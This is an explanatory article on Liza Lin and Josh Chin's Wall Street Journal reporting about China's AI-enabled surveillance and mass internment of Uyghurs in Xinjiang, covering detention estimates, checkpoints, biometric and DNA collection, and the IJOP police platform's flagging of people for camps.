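# Liza Lin's reporting on AI surveillance and mass internment in Xinjiang

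## The internment campaign and who reported it at the Journal

Liza Lin reports on technology for The Wall Street Journal from Singapore. She and her colleague Josh Chin wrote *Surveillance State* (2022), a book about how the Chinese government uses cameras, data and artificial intelligence to watch people and shape what they do. The book grew out of a series the two led at the Journal in 2017. Part of that work concerns Xinjiang, the region in China's far northwest that is home to the Uyghurs, its largest Turkic Muslim people, and to Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim groups. From 2017 the authorities there sent perhaps a million people without trial to internment camps for political indoctrination, and police used data systems to help choose whom to detain. Chin did most of the reporting inside Xinjiang, while Lin traced the companies that supplied the equipment.

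### From the Urumqi riots to the camps

Uyghurs twice briefly had their own state, in the 1930s and 1940s, and some of Xinjiang's 11 million Uyghurs still want one. In 2009 ethnic riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed almost 200 people. Knife and bomb attacks followed in 2013 and 2014, and the government blamed militants from Xinjiang. In May 2014 it responded with the "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". Formal arrests in the region then tripled compared with the previous five years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Eradicating Ideological Viruses*, a 2018 report drawing on interviews with 58 former residents.

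The harsher phase began in August 2016, when the Communist Party moved Chen Quanguo from Tibet to run Xinjiang. Chen brought methods from Tibet, including the convenience police station, a small street-corner post connected to nearby cameras. In the BuzzFeed News article *This Is What A 21st-Century Police State Really Looks Like*, Megha Rajagopalan (2017) described thousands of these stations, with police and paramilitary troops every few hundred feet. Adrian Zenz, a researcher then at the European School of Culture and Theology in Germany, calculated that domestic security spending in the first half of 2017 was 45% higher than in the same months of 2016.

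Political education centres already existed, but they began to fill in the spring of 2017. China does not class this kind of detention as criminal punishment, so detainees had no charge or sentence. Rajagopalan could give only the likely reasons for detention: a trip to a Muslim country, a convicted relative, a suspect file on a phone, or an appearance of piety. Prisons and pre-trial detention centres filled at the same time. Those are formal institutions, whereas the political education centres, as Human Rights Watch noted, have no basis in Chinese law.

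### How many people

The government has never published a count of camp inmates, but the usual estimate is about one million. *China’s Uighur Camps Swell as Beijing Widens the Dragnet* (2018), published in the Journal that August, attributed a figure of "up to one million", or about 7% of Xinjiang's Muslims, to US officials and United Nations experts. Leaked Chinese public security documents later gave researchers firmer evidence, recording 892,000 people from 68 counties as detained in the spring of 2018. Zenz derived a detention rate of 12.3% for counties where non-Han groups form the majority, and extrapolated to about one million people for the whole region. The food subsidies that the Xinjiang government provided for camps in its minority areas in 2018, 1.6 billion yuan, would have fed just under a million people. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Zenz's includes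 people in prisons and pre-trial detention, while the food money covers only the camps.

Official statistics exist for the prisons. Xinjiang's procuratorate, the regional prosecution service, reported in February 2022 that prosecutors had charged 540,826 people since 2017, including 215,823 in 2017 alone. Human Rights Watch (2022) reasoned that courts must have convicted nearly all of them, because China's conviction rate exceeds 99.9%. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, a Washington advocacy group, updated the total to 578,645 by the end of 2022 and estimated that one Uyghur in 26 was in prison. The Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) estimates about half a million prison terms by checking the judicial statistics against the number and size of known prisons and against local imprisonment rates.

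These totals are better supported than the camp estimates because they start from numbers the state released. They are also less specific, since they include every prosecution in the region, even for ordinary theft. Amnesty International's *Like we were enemies in a war* points out that earlier court figures reportedly counted suspended sentences and house detention too.

Camp detention declined after a peak in 2019, according to ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026). The Xinjiang Victims Database cites numerous signs that the authorities had largely wound the camps down by late that year, and it has documented what happened to more than 1,000 people after their release. Some former inmates were later imprisoned, and the database describes a seemingly significant minority whose return home did not last. But Amnesty International cautions that nobody knows how many of the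 people in the prison statistics were first held in a camp. Some people were also sent to camps after serving criminal sentences. According to an Urumqi police report, a Uyghur man named Rustem Dadihan finished a criminal sentence on 28 February 2019, and police took him from the detention centre to a "Vocational Education Center" for "transformation through education".

As of August 2026, some of the camps appeared to have closed, but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remained in prison, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). It cited a May 2026 Financial Times analysis, which found that Xinjiang apparently had the world's highest prison capacity relative to population. Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025) covers a report with a somewhat higher estimate of more than half a million, which also counts people in extrajudicial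 internment.

Outsiders can no longer check such totals closely. In 2019 the regional high court stopped publishing its breakdown of sentences, after Human Rights Watch had pointed out that 87% of them were for at least five years. The procuratorate then left the prosecution count out of its report for 2023. The average term is close to ten years, so many of the people sentenced in 2017 and 2018 should still be in prison. The Xinjiang Victims Database has recorded 177 people who died while serving their terms.

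### Beijing's account and the UN assessment

China's official accounts of the camps overlapped, though *Kinas undertrykkelse fortsætter*, by the Danish journalist Kristian Stoffer Nielsen (2026), presents them in sequence, with officials saying first that the camps did not exist, then that they were necessary, and in 2019 that they had closed. The official Xinjiang Daily reported as early as April 2017 that more than 2,000 people had gone to a "study and training center" in the city of Hotan. In August 2018 Hu Lianhe, a party official with a role in Xinjiang policy, told a UN committee in Geneva, "There is no such thing as re-education centers." *Muslim detentions* (2018) recounts that at the same meeting China described the facilities as mild corrective institutions that provide job training. The Journal treated Hu's remarks as the first public acknowledgement of the camps by a senior official.

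China defends the centres by saying it has to stop violent separatists. It also says the centres teach Mandarin, law and a trade to "criminals involved in minor offenses", and that the state puts money into the local economy and helps Uyghurs into universities and government jobs. The security claim had some basis, since counterterrorism experts told the Journal that dozens of Uyghurs had joined Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. But many specialists on the region blamed the unrest mainly on heavy-handed policing, limits on religion and favourable treatment of migrants from elsewhere in China. The Journal also found secular, old and infirm people among the inmates, and a threat from dozens of fighters does little to explain their detention. China has allowed no independent monitoring that could confirm the training.

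The UN human rights office had been receiving allegations since late 2017 (OHCHR, 2022), and it published its own assessment on 31 August 2022. It concluded that China had committed "serious human rights violations" in its campaign against terrorism and "extremism" (WorldECR, *OHCHR report gives weight to Xinjiang human rights concerns*, 2022). It also judged allegations of torture, ill-treatment and individual incidents of sexual violence credible (UN News, *UN report finds it 'reasonable to conclude' forced labour present in Xinjiang*, 2022). The office said the abuses "may constitute" crimes against humanity, while Human Rights Watch says they do, and no court has ruled on the question.

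Beijing dismissed the assessment. Three years later, Amnesty International's *China* (2025) reported that Beijing had ignored the assessment's recommendations, and in February 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said he regretted the lack of follow-up. His office has given no substantive public update on its monitoring of Xinjiang since 2022.

### The Journal's stories and their authors

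Lin came to surveillance through business news. After nine years at Bloomberg she joined the Journal, and in 2017 she was covering start-ups from Shanghai. She told David Barboza (2022), in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance State*, that she had been "following the money", which was pouring into AI, especially facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image to a stored identity. At the office of SenseTime, one of the companies raising money, she and Chin saw a wall-sized screen showing live video of the street outside, with software boxing and labelling every passer-by and vehicle ("red shirt", "green Toyota"). The company told them that police were buying the technology.

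The result was *China's All-Seeing Surveillance State Is Reading Its Citizens' Faces*. Political Wire excerpted it on 26 June 2017 in *China Is Reading Its Citizens' Faces* (2017), and Jeremy Goldkorn's newsletter the next day, *China's 170 million surveillance cameras know your face* (2017), names Chin and Lin as the reporters. The story covered surveillance across the whole country and the private companies that were profiting from government demand. At most, it alluded to Xinjiang in a phrase about iris scanners at checkpoints "in troubled regions".

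Chin told Barboza that the Journal turned to Xinjiang after a friend of an editor in Hong Kong came back from the region talking about checkpoints with iris scanners. In October 2017, Chin and a video journalist, Clément Bürge, drove in from neighbouring Gansu province in a hired car because they expected surveillance to pick them up at an airport. BuzzFeed News ran Rajagopalan's article on 17 October, before they could publish. She had interviewed more than two dozen Uyghurs over two months, and in September had stood outside a walled compound in Kashgar, a former school, where a policeman made her delete a photograph. "People disappear inside that place," the owner of a nearby business told her. Chin has said that BuzzFeed got there first. Others were early too. RealClearBooks' *'Reeducating' Xinjiang's Muslims* (2019) credits Gerry Shih of the Associated Press, Maya Wang of Human Rights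 Watch and, with particular emphasis, the Uyghur service of Radio Free Asia.

The Journal published its account of the drive, *Twelve Days in Xinjiang*, about 19 December 2017, under Chin and Bürge's bylines. Lin has no byline on it, and the checkpoints and police stops it describes happened to Chin and Bürge. The story was mainly about surveillance but also reported a network of detention facilities. In the text that Stare Into The Lights My Pretties reposted as *12 Days In Xinjiang*, the reporters come to a new compound half an hour south of Kashgar, with razor wire on the walls and watchtowers at two corners. Villagers called it a detention centre, while a man near the entrance said it was a school and advised them to leave.

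Back in Beijing, Chin looked for someone who could explain what they had seen. Uyghur activists put him in touch with Tahir Hamut, a poet and filmmaker who had reached the United States with his family. Hamut may have been the only person the reporters could find who had seen the system introduced, had got out and could speak freely. He feared for relatives at home and first asked the Journal to withhold his name, but then decided that the story would carry more weight if it named him.

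The Wall Street Journal's coverage turned to the camps themselves on 17 August 2018. *Evidence of Abuse, Deaths in Xinjiang Camps Emerges* (Beach, 2018) credits the report to Eva Dou, Jeremy Page and Chin; Lin is again not listed. Melissa Hanham, a satellite-imagery specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, examined images of a camp in Shule county, near Kashgar, taken from April 2017 to 15 August 2018. The camp had doubled in size since Journal reporters visited it in November 2017, and builders had worked at some sites within the previous two weeks. The reporters also interviewed six former inmates, who said guards bound detainees to chairs and underfed them, and three dozen relatives of detainees, five of whom said family members had died in a camp or soon after leaving one.

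Satellite pictures establish that construction took place, but they do not show how many people a building holds, so the Journal relied on the UN experts and US officials for the total number of detainees. The testimony about conditions came from a small number of people, at least one of whom gave only a first name. A later and much larger satellite survey, BuzzFeed News' *China Secretly Built A Vast New Infrastructure To Imprison Muslims*, supports the story's main claim. It identified more than 260 structures built since 2017 that had features of fortified detention compounds.

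Lin was the first author of the next story, dated 26 November 2019. In *U.S. Tech Companies Prop Up China’s Vast Surveillance Network*, Lin and Chin (2019) reported that Intel, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and other American companies had aided and profited from China's surveillance industry. Researchers had given Lin the idea by telling her that much of the equipment originated in Silicon Valley. She checked this by reading hundreds of government contracts for the brands and specifications they named, she later told Zoe Beketova, a science-writing student at MIT. By the time the story ran, the 2017 series had won Lin and her team a 2018 Gerald Loeb Award for business journalism.

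Early in 2020 China expelled Chin and two other Journal reporters, citing a headline on an opinion column, which the news staff had no part in. In Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (2023), Chin recalls waiting outside a meeting at the foreign ministry. When his bureau chief came out pale, Chin joked, "Did they kick you out?" Chin himself had been expelled and had five days to leave. He says China had not expelled several reporters from one news organisation at once since the Mao era. The United States responded by expelling Chinese journalists, and China then expelled more Americans. Chin and Lin had begun their book in China and finished it outside the country, relying more on documents and on phone calls, which they thought were harder to monitor than chat apps.

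*Surveillance State* came out in September 2022. In a Sinica podcast conversation, transcribed in The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, Lin said that when they split the work, Chin took "the more sinister aspects" and she took the side that many Chinese city-dwellers find attractive. Chin reported the sections on Xinjiang, Uganda, New York and Shenzhen, and most of the material on elite politics. Lin covered the Chinese and American technology companies and the city of Hangzhou, where officials used the same kinds of systems for tasks such as managing traffic. "A lot of the corporate supply chain stuff came down to me," she said. They shared some chapters, including the one on privacy. The opening chapters, which follow Hamut and his wife through the police stations of Urumqi, come from Chin's reporting.

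## Checkpoints, cameras and biometric records

When Josh Chin and Clément Bürge drove into Xinjiang from Gansu in October 2017, police at Xingxing Gorge ordered them out of the car and asked why they had come. Other drivers, most of them not Han Chinese, had to pass through electronic gateways that scanned their ID cards and faces. The card gave police a name and number, and the face scan linked the card to the person carrying it. Much of the equipment that Chin and Bürge described in their story for the Journal depended on the same pairing of card and face.

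### Roads, markets and street posts

At the entrance to Hami, a city of half a million, police recorded the reporters' passport numbers while they waited in front of a bank of screens showing nearby camera feeds. Cameras lined the road into town every few hundred feet, and one filmed the customers of a small noodle shop. The owner said the government had ordered every restaurant in the area to install cameras that year. To buy petrol, drivers swiped an ID card and looked into a camera, which linked each purchase to a name. In Kashgar a machine scanned each driver's face, police searched the engine and boot, and passengers got out to run their bags through an X-ray machine.

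Checkpoints further west added iris scanners, which can identify people who have left their card at home, and body scanners, which check for hidden objects. In *One by One, My Friends Were Sent to the Camps*, the poet Tahir Hamut Izgil (2021) describes a scanner at Urumqi airport in 2017, an improvised conveyor belt that carried him around a pillar with his hands in the air while a computer took readings. Han passengers went through the ordinary check and on to their gates.

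Number-plate cameras identify a car, but police still have to find out who is in it. Chin and Bürge were driving on a dirt road in Shanshan county, after officials had ordered them to leave a nearby town, when a police cruiser blocked their path and an SUV pulled up behind. Half a dozen officers demanded their passports. One explained that cameras had read their out-of-town plates and sent an alert. "We check every car that's not from Xinjiang," he said, so the alert may have had nothing to do with their being journalists.

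Parhat Imin, a fruit vendor in Urumqi, swiped his ID card at a telecommunications office that summer to pay an overdue phone bill, and his photograph came up marked with an "X". Every scan of the card after that set off an alarm. Imin didn't know what the mark meant, but he supposed he was on a watch list because he was a Uyghur with a police record, which included six months in jail for obstructing the officials who shut his shop after the 2009 riots. He had recently remarried and had not dared to visit his wife's family in southern Xinjiang. The Urumqi police did not answer the Journal's questions, so the story rests on Imin's word, but Izgil describes something similar in New Lines' *How I Escaped China's War on Uyghurs*. He writes that people in Urumqi would say someone had been arrested because of a "dot" on their ID.

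Imin lived in Erdaoqiao, the centre of Uyghur life in the city, where a convenience police station stood every couple of hundred yards. The officers inside offered water and phone charging, watched the feeds from nearby cameras and called in young Uyghur men to have their phones checked. Nearby businesses had plastic alarm buttons connected to the station. According to Chin and Lin's book, excerpted in Alice Friedemann's *Book review of “Surveillance State”*, Chen Quanguo built 4,900 of these stations in his first four months and ordered at least 2,800 more over the next year and a half. The first batch alone gave Xinjiang twenty times as many police stations per head as Chicago.

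The cost is harder to establish. Industrial Securities, a Chinese brokerage, found that the government had announced more than $1 billion of security-related investment projects in Xinjiang in the first quarter of 2017, compared with $27 million in all of 2015. Chin and Bürge quoted the comparison, but it counts announced projects, so Adrian Zenz's spending figures for the first half of 2017 are a better guide to what the region spent. An executive of CloudWalk, which had sold facial-recognition algorithms to police, said at a trade fair that Xinjiang used as much equipment to watch 100,000 people as other places used to watch millions, though he had a commercial interest in promoting the technology.

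When Rajagopalan asked that autumn why Xinjiang needed such surveillance, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang replied, "We have never heard about these measures taken by local authorities." A Han wine merchant in Korla, however, told the Journal that the checks were necessary for safety but bad for trade, because people had to show ID as soon as they went out.

### Phones, mosques and knives

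Police at a wooden table on a street near Xinjiang University were stopping some pedestrians and searching their phones. One officer said he only had to connect a phone to his hand-held scanner to see its contents. The scanner resembled one made by Meiya Pico, a company that had worked with the Urumqi police to adapt a tool for investigating economic crime. The company had claimed on its website that the device could read the files on 90% of smartphones and compare them with a police antiterrorism database. According to the book, police searched phones for more than 53,000 identifiers of Islamic or political activity, and could interrogate someone for having a copy of the Koran or an encrypted chat app. Some Uyghurs responded by carrying a second, empty phone when they went out.

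Mosques also had cameras. In 2017, China Communications Services, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Telecom, signed contracts worth more than $38 million for mosque surveillance and data platforms in the region. Gates at mosque entrances, most of them with facial recognition, could record the names of people who attended prayers. Two former government workers told Amnesty International that officials also put cameras outside the houses of families they were monitoring.

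QR codes linked people's identities to places and objects. One on the wall of Izgil's film company held details of every employee, and a neighbourhood official came to scan it twice a week. He kept coming after the company had closed and its staff had left, until Izgil gave him the key. In Aksu, a knife seller had spent thousands of dollars on a machine that converted a customer's ID number, photograph, ethnicity and address into a QR code and lasered it into the blade. Police who found the knife could trace its buyer.

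Amnesty International's *The omnipresent surveillance state* draws on interviews with 65 former residents from minority groups. In it, a former government employee whom Amnesty calls Azat says officials collected information on "who you travel with, where you sleep, and who you talked to". Anyone who phoned a person of interest, or shared a hotel with one, went on a list. Much of the information reportedly went to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that combines data from many sources and flags people for investigation.

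### The Izgil case

Izgil, a poet, appears in the Journal's story and the book as Tahir Hamut. In May 2017 a neighbourhood official phoned to say that the police were fingerprinting everyone who had been abroad. When he and his wife, Merhaba, reached the station basement, they learned that the police also wanted to take blood samples and record their voices and faces.

An assistant pricked Izgil's index finger and dripped the blood onto a sponge in a matchbox-sized container, and a colleague wrote Izgil's name and ID number on the lid. Izgil then read aloud from a newspaper for two minutes. He rolled each finger over a scanner, which rejected any print that wasn't good enough. For the face scan, he had to turn his head right and left, tilt it up and down and open his mouth, holding each position for two seconds. The computer stopped if he moved at the wrong speed. He completed the scan on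 his third attempt and Merhaba on her sixth.

Macmillan's *Dystopia on the Doorstep*, the published introduction to *Surveillance State*, gives the same order of events and the same number of attempts. The 2017 article is shorter but consistent. The book and Izgil differ on small details. In the book, the camera has three small lenses, whereas Izgil remembers one flat lens about 20 centimetres long. In the book, police officers are at the computers, but Izgil says the operators were Uyghur women on loan from another government department. A 2022 Michigan Public review of the book adds an iris scan, which none of the three accounts mentions.

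The accounts of how the family got its passports back are harder to reconcile. In the 2017 article, Izgil bribes officials with more than $9,000 and falsely claims that his daughter needs epilepsy treatment in America. In his own telling, he paid nearly $10,000 to a neurologist, a brain-scan technician and a hospital administrator for false medical papers, and the police returned the passports after a formal application. He also gives two dates for reaching the United States, late August 2017 in The Atlantic and 25 September in New Lines.

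None of this casts much doubt on what happened in the basement, but all three accounts go back to one man, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Better support comes from Amnesty's interviewees, who also described the authorities collecting biometric data, and from procurement records that Human Rights Watch found and the Journal reviewed. The records show that Xinjiang police had ordered three-dimensional face cameras, voice-analysis systems and DNA sequencers. The book goes further, saying that cameras could now recognise Izgil from any angle. That is a reasonable inference from the equipment, but he never reports a camera identifying him.

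On 28 June the couple went to the neighbourhood committee to fill in a one-page population form. Güljan, the official responsible for their building, filled in most of it from notes in a blue binder. The form asked when and why Izgil had come to Urumqi, whether he prayed, who had taught him about religion, where his passport was, whom he knew abroad, whether he had been in a camp and what he drove. Izgil recounts the conversation in New Lines. He told Güljan the family had no religion, and she wrote it down, though she knew it was untrue. He admitted to passing through Istanbul on a package tour of Europe. Turkey was on a list of 26 countries the authorities linked to terrorism, and Güljan told him the stopover counted.

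Izgil took a copy of the form out of China. *Population Data Collection Forms*, from the University of British Columbia's Xinjiang Documentation Project, explains how its boxes were scored. Everyone began with 100 points and lost 10 for each of ten characteristics, including being Uyghur, being aged 15 to 55, being unemployed, holding a passport, praying daily and having contacts abroad. A score of 80 or more meant "trustworthy", 50 to 70 "ordinary" and 40 or less "untrustworthy". In July 2017 Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk* had reported on a document from an Urumqi neighbourhood committee that set out the same scoring.

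Izgil was a Uyghur in his forties who had a passport and had visited Turkey, so his score on this scale was 60 before any questions about religion. Ticks for daily prayer and religious knowledge would have lowered it to 40 and made him "untrustworthy". According to rumour in Urumqi, even "ordinary" people could be sent to "study". His lie, which was recorded as fact, may therefore have mattered a good deal.

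### DNA in Sichuan and Xinjiang

In December 2017, Lin reported from Qianwei, a county in Sichuan province, well outside Xinjiang. That spring, police had gone into schools, from kindergartens upwards, and told hundreds of boys to spit into small boxes until the filter paper inside turned from pink to white. The Wall Street Journal's *China Snares Innocent and Guilty Alike to Build World’s Biggest DNA Database* (2017), which carries Lin's photographs of one of the schools, explains that the police were trying to solve the murder of two shopkeepers nine years earlier. They had considered testing all 130,000 residents of one town, but worried about the cost and a public outcry. They then realised that one sample from each clan would be enough, and that most clans had a child in school.

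Police forces across China have bought kits for Y-STR testing, according to The Strategist's *Genomic surveillance*. These kits read markers on the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons almost unchanged, so a boy's saliva can point to an uncle or a cousin. Qianwei police wrote in state media that the samples had led them to the killer, who confessed. State media also said the police had told the public they were tracing trafficked children, but several pupils told the Journal they had heard no explanation.

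Human Rights Watch counted 44 million entries in the national DNA database in late 2015. The Journal reported 54 million profiles two years later and a police target of 100 million records by 2020, and Citizen Lab (2022) gives 68 million samples as of 2018. *China collects DNA from tens of millions, using US gear* (2020), a New York Times report carried by ABS-CBN, describes how police collected blood from men and boys across the country from late 2017 to map the genetics of some 700 million males. Some officers doubted the value of so many samples. Police in the oil town of Daqing said their 340,000 profiles had helped solve 136 crimes, or one for every 2,500 people sampled.

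Police in Xinjiang collected DNA without a particular crime to solve. Official documents uncovered by Human Rights Watch called for samples from all residents aged 12 to 65, including women. A Nature report carried by Scientific American confirmed that Xinjiang police had bought enough sequencing machines to process up to 2,000 samples a day. That is well beyond the needs of routine forensic work, but at about 730,000 samples a year, these machines alone could not have quickly covered the region's 23 million people. Some of the biometric data came from "Physicals for All", a public health check-up programme. A leaked Urumqi police database, which The Intercept (2021) analysed, contains evidence that data from these check-ups fed into police surveillance.

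Police elsewhere used similar pretexts. In Baishan, near the North Korean border, police told residents of an old people's home that they were getting free health checks. But police also had to consider public opinion. When officers in the eastern city of Binzhou swabbed 3,500 students in 2013 over stolen phones and computers, state-backed newspapers joined in the criticism. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security said it was too early, for ethical and privacy reasons, to record every citizen's DNA, but two years later authorities in Xinjiang were doing something close to that.

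### Did Xinjiang's methods spread?

Zhu Shengwu, a Chinese human rights lawyer, told the Journal in 2017 that the authorities were learning lessons in Xinjiang and applying them in the east. In 2022, when The China Project interviewed Chin and Lin, Chin said this had happened during the pandemic. His Beijing apartment complex had closed all its entrances but one and issued passes to residents, a method known as "closed management" that he traced to Xinjiang. Lin compared the health-check booths on street corners to Xinjiang's police posts, and the coloured health codes on people's phones to the assessments that could send a Uyghur to a camp. She thought having a model in Xinjiang had made the national system faster to set up.

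The measures were similar, but that doesn't establish where they came from. The book describes the neighbourhood wardens who went door to door in 2020 as a return to the Mao era, and it dates "grid management", which divides a neighbourhood into squares with a manager for each, to the early 2000s. To trace travellers from Wuhan, officials used phone location data tied to ID numbers, a national system with no obvious origin in Xinjiang. Even so, they needed almost two weeks to find one woman who had gone to Wencheng, in the east. Xinjiang also took ideas from the rest of China. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* describes the "Safe City" systems in dozens of Xinjiang localities as a version of nationwide camera programmes.

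A bad health code could mean detention, as Lin pointed out, but it depended on a person's possible exposure to a virus, whereas Uyghurs lost points for being Uyghur. China also dropped the health code controls at the end of 2022. The claim that Xinjiang's surveillance spread is stronger for other minority areas. Chin and Lin report that mosque-monitoring systems reached Gansu and Ningxia, home to many Hui Muslims, and that the authorities put more than 180 cameras in seven Tibetan Buddhist monasteries in Sichuan.

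In Hangzhou, Lin found residents who liked state surveillance, though she and Chin had begun by assuming that all of it was harmful. Alibaba, the technology company based there, used cameras and vehicle data to adjust traffic lights and alert police to accidents within twenty seconds. By Alibaba's own figures, the city fell from fifth to 57th among China's most congested. One man told Lin that after passers-by pulled his mother from a river, her ambulance reached hospital in half the usual time because the system turned the lights green for it.

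Other success stories proved unreliable when Lin checked them. She spent a day at a housing compound where facial recognition had supposedly helped to find lost children and people with dementia. The management office was playing a promotional video of one such rescue, and the woman at the counter told her, "Oh, that was me. And we were acting." Hangzhou's street wardens did have useful software that alerted them to rubbish and badly parked bicycles, but it also had a category for "abnormal gathering of people", which included protests. A Hangzhou resident could reasonably welcome the cameras even though the system could also be used to report a demonstration. Unlike Xinjiang, Hangzhou did not treat a whole people as suspects.

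### What visitors saw after 2020

Chin and Lin date the first easing in Xinjiang to late 2019, when patrols and razor wire began to thin out, but the change was slow. A Los Angeles Times reporter spent a week there in late 2020. The resulting story, *‘Will they let us live?’* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), in the copy carried by Turkistan Times, describes cameras over every street and inside every taxi, and police at bus stops and shops.

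An Associated Press reporter who made two trips, one of them a state tour, wrote in an article carried by the Taipei Times that by 2021 nearly all the razor wire was gone, along with many of the cameras, checkpoints and police stations. Control was tighter in the villages. A dozen cars followed the reporter through Aksu at four in the morning, and a shop assistant who had chatted freely made a zipping motion across her mouth after minders visited her.

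Later visitors give similar accounts. In Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* (2024), a visitor who had seen Xinjiang in 2019 says that by 2023 the checkpoints between cities and the face scanners in parks and markets had disappeared, though police still registered him when he got off the train at Yarkant. Patrik Meyer, who describes a trip with a group of Chinese researchers in *Lives of Uyghurs in Xinjiang settling into new normal*, wrote in Fair Observer that he saw no checkpoints or street ID checks in seven days. Travelling with the group may have affected what he saw, but his account of checkpoints is consistent with the others.

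ABC News' *After years of brutal repression, China's Communist Party tries to turn Xinjiang into a tourism hotspot* reported in 2023 that a vast network of facial-recognition cameras had replaced the checkpoints, whereas the Associated Press had seen many cameras removed. Both may be right, since fewer, better cameras could provide the same surveillance. Visitors can count cameras but can't tell what they are connected to. None of the dated visits took place after 2023, so they don't show what the streets are like in 2026.

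More recently, Human Rights Watch (2025) found that the authorities were letting some Uyghurs travel abroad, from Urumqi and two other cities in the north, on strict conditions. Most still could not leave. Meanwhile, tourists were arriving in enormous numbers, according to the BBC's *300 million tourists just visited China's stunning Xinjiang region* (2025).

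## How the police data platform flagged people for detention

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) linked each person's records by ID number and sent police the names of people who met its criteria for suspicion. Officers questioned those people, and officials then decided whether to leave them alone, watch them or detain them. This was a form of predictive policing, the use of data to select people for police action before any crime is known.

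Most of the public evidence about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch and leaked documents. Chin and Lin also describe it in their book, but in the passage on its data sources, which Friedemann quotes, they credit Human Rights Watch. On Gaslit Nation, Chin called the system a "data fusion platform" whose first purpose was military counter-terrorism, and said it rated people by the threat they might pose in future.

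The platform's Chinese name does come from the military. It contains the phrase "integrated joint operations", a concept China's army has promoted since the mid-2000s, according to *The PLA's Pursuit of Enhanced Joint Operations Capabilities* (Sugiura, 2022). A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. These facts make Chin's account plausible, though they don't identify an earlier military system. The platform also had police predecessors. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security began building "integrated information platforms" to pool police records, and in 2003 it adopted "intelligence-led policing", a model that British police had pioneered.

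### Inside the police app

Police and other officials communicated with the platform through a phone app, and Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app, and Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* presented the results in May 2019. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the police servers. They rebuilt as many screens as they could from a version dated 20 November 2017, read the source code for the rest, and showed the screens to someone familiar with the app, who recognised it.

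The app's code shows what its designers planned for, which may differ from how police used it. Human Rights Watch corrected its report, which had first said that the app checked ID photographs with one Chinese company's facial recognition software. That company's code was actually in the log-in function and did not work. The central system, where the platform compared records, remains "largely a black box".

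Officials used the app to record where they had met someone, with choices that included a home visit, the street and a political education camp. They then entered details such as the person's height, blood type and political affiliation. Another page covered religion and activities abroad, and listed 36 "person types" of special interest. The platform also drew on cameras, checkpoints, electricity records, parcel deliveries and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying numbers of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that collected the same numbers from people who thought they were only showing their ID cards.

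Much of the platform seems to have used simple "if a, then b" rules. For example, it sent an alert if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. It also sent alerts about people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long" or left the area where they were registered, and about phones that had gone "off-grid". A person could come under suspicion just because a relative had opened a new phone account.

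Officers received these alerts as "investigative missions", with the person's details and the reason for the inquiry. For high electricity use, they chose an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation at all. They then recorded whether the police should investigate further. They might also have to check for any of 51 internet tools the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. For an ID card that had gone out of use, the menu included the explanation that its owner had been "subjected to political education", so an officer could be looking for someone the authorities had already interned.

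A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin described one such inquiry. An official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said eleven years, the police told her she was lying and said it was seven. Her mother was so frightened that she accidentally hung up, and she then used her son's ID to get a new SIM card. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

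Police could respond faster at checkpoints. When the platform recognises someone, the code provides for collecting information, holding the person for interrogation, or arresting them immediately. People could also be flagged after their release from detention. A man called Alim moved about freely for a week after leaving a detention centre, then set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him that they updated the list every day and that he had better stay at home.

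A case in the leaked Urumqi police database shows most of these steps. The platform sent police an order to investigate a WeChat group called "Travelers", because someone in it had offered free travel to a woman related to a supposed extremist. Police picked up one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect him, but they confiscated his phone and arranged for an official to visit and watch his household, apparently because his sister had joined an online religious discussion.

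### One week in June 2017

The China Cables are secret documents that exiled Uyghurs passed to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published them in November 2019. They include four bulletins about the platform's findings from the party command in charge of the crackdown. The command issued more than one bulletin a day in late June 2017, and Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, handwrote instructions on these four.

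Some searches in the bulletins are very simple. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same ID card. The command's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

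A larger search concerned Zapya, an app for sending files directly from one phone to another. The command's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users since July 2016. The platform compared them with other lists, such as unauthorised imams, people linked to them and people whose phones had gone dead more than three times, which left 40,557 people, or 2.2% of the users. Local officials had three days to report on these people. They were to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion into "concentrated training" and continue checking. The search described in the bulletin is narrower than in some summaries of the leak, which say that the platform flagged all the Uyghur users for investigation.

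The command's *Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports what happened to people flagged in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. It gives the widely reported total of 24,412 suspicious people. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64.2%) to "education and training", meaning the camps, criminally detained 706 (2.9%), and put 2,096 (8.6%) under preventive surveillance. Another 5,508 (22.6%) were "temporarily unable to be detained". The bulletin gives no outcome for the remaining 419 (1.7%).

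| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Share detained either way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | none listed | 68% |
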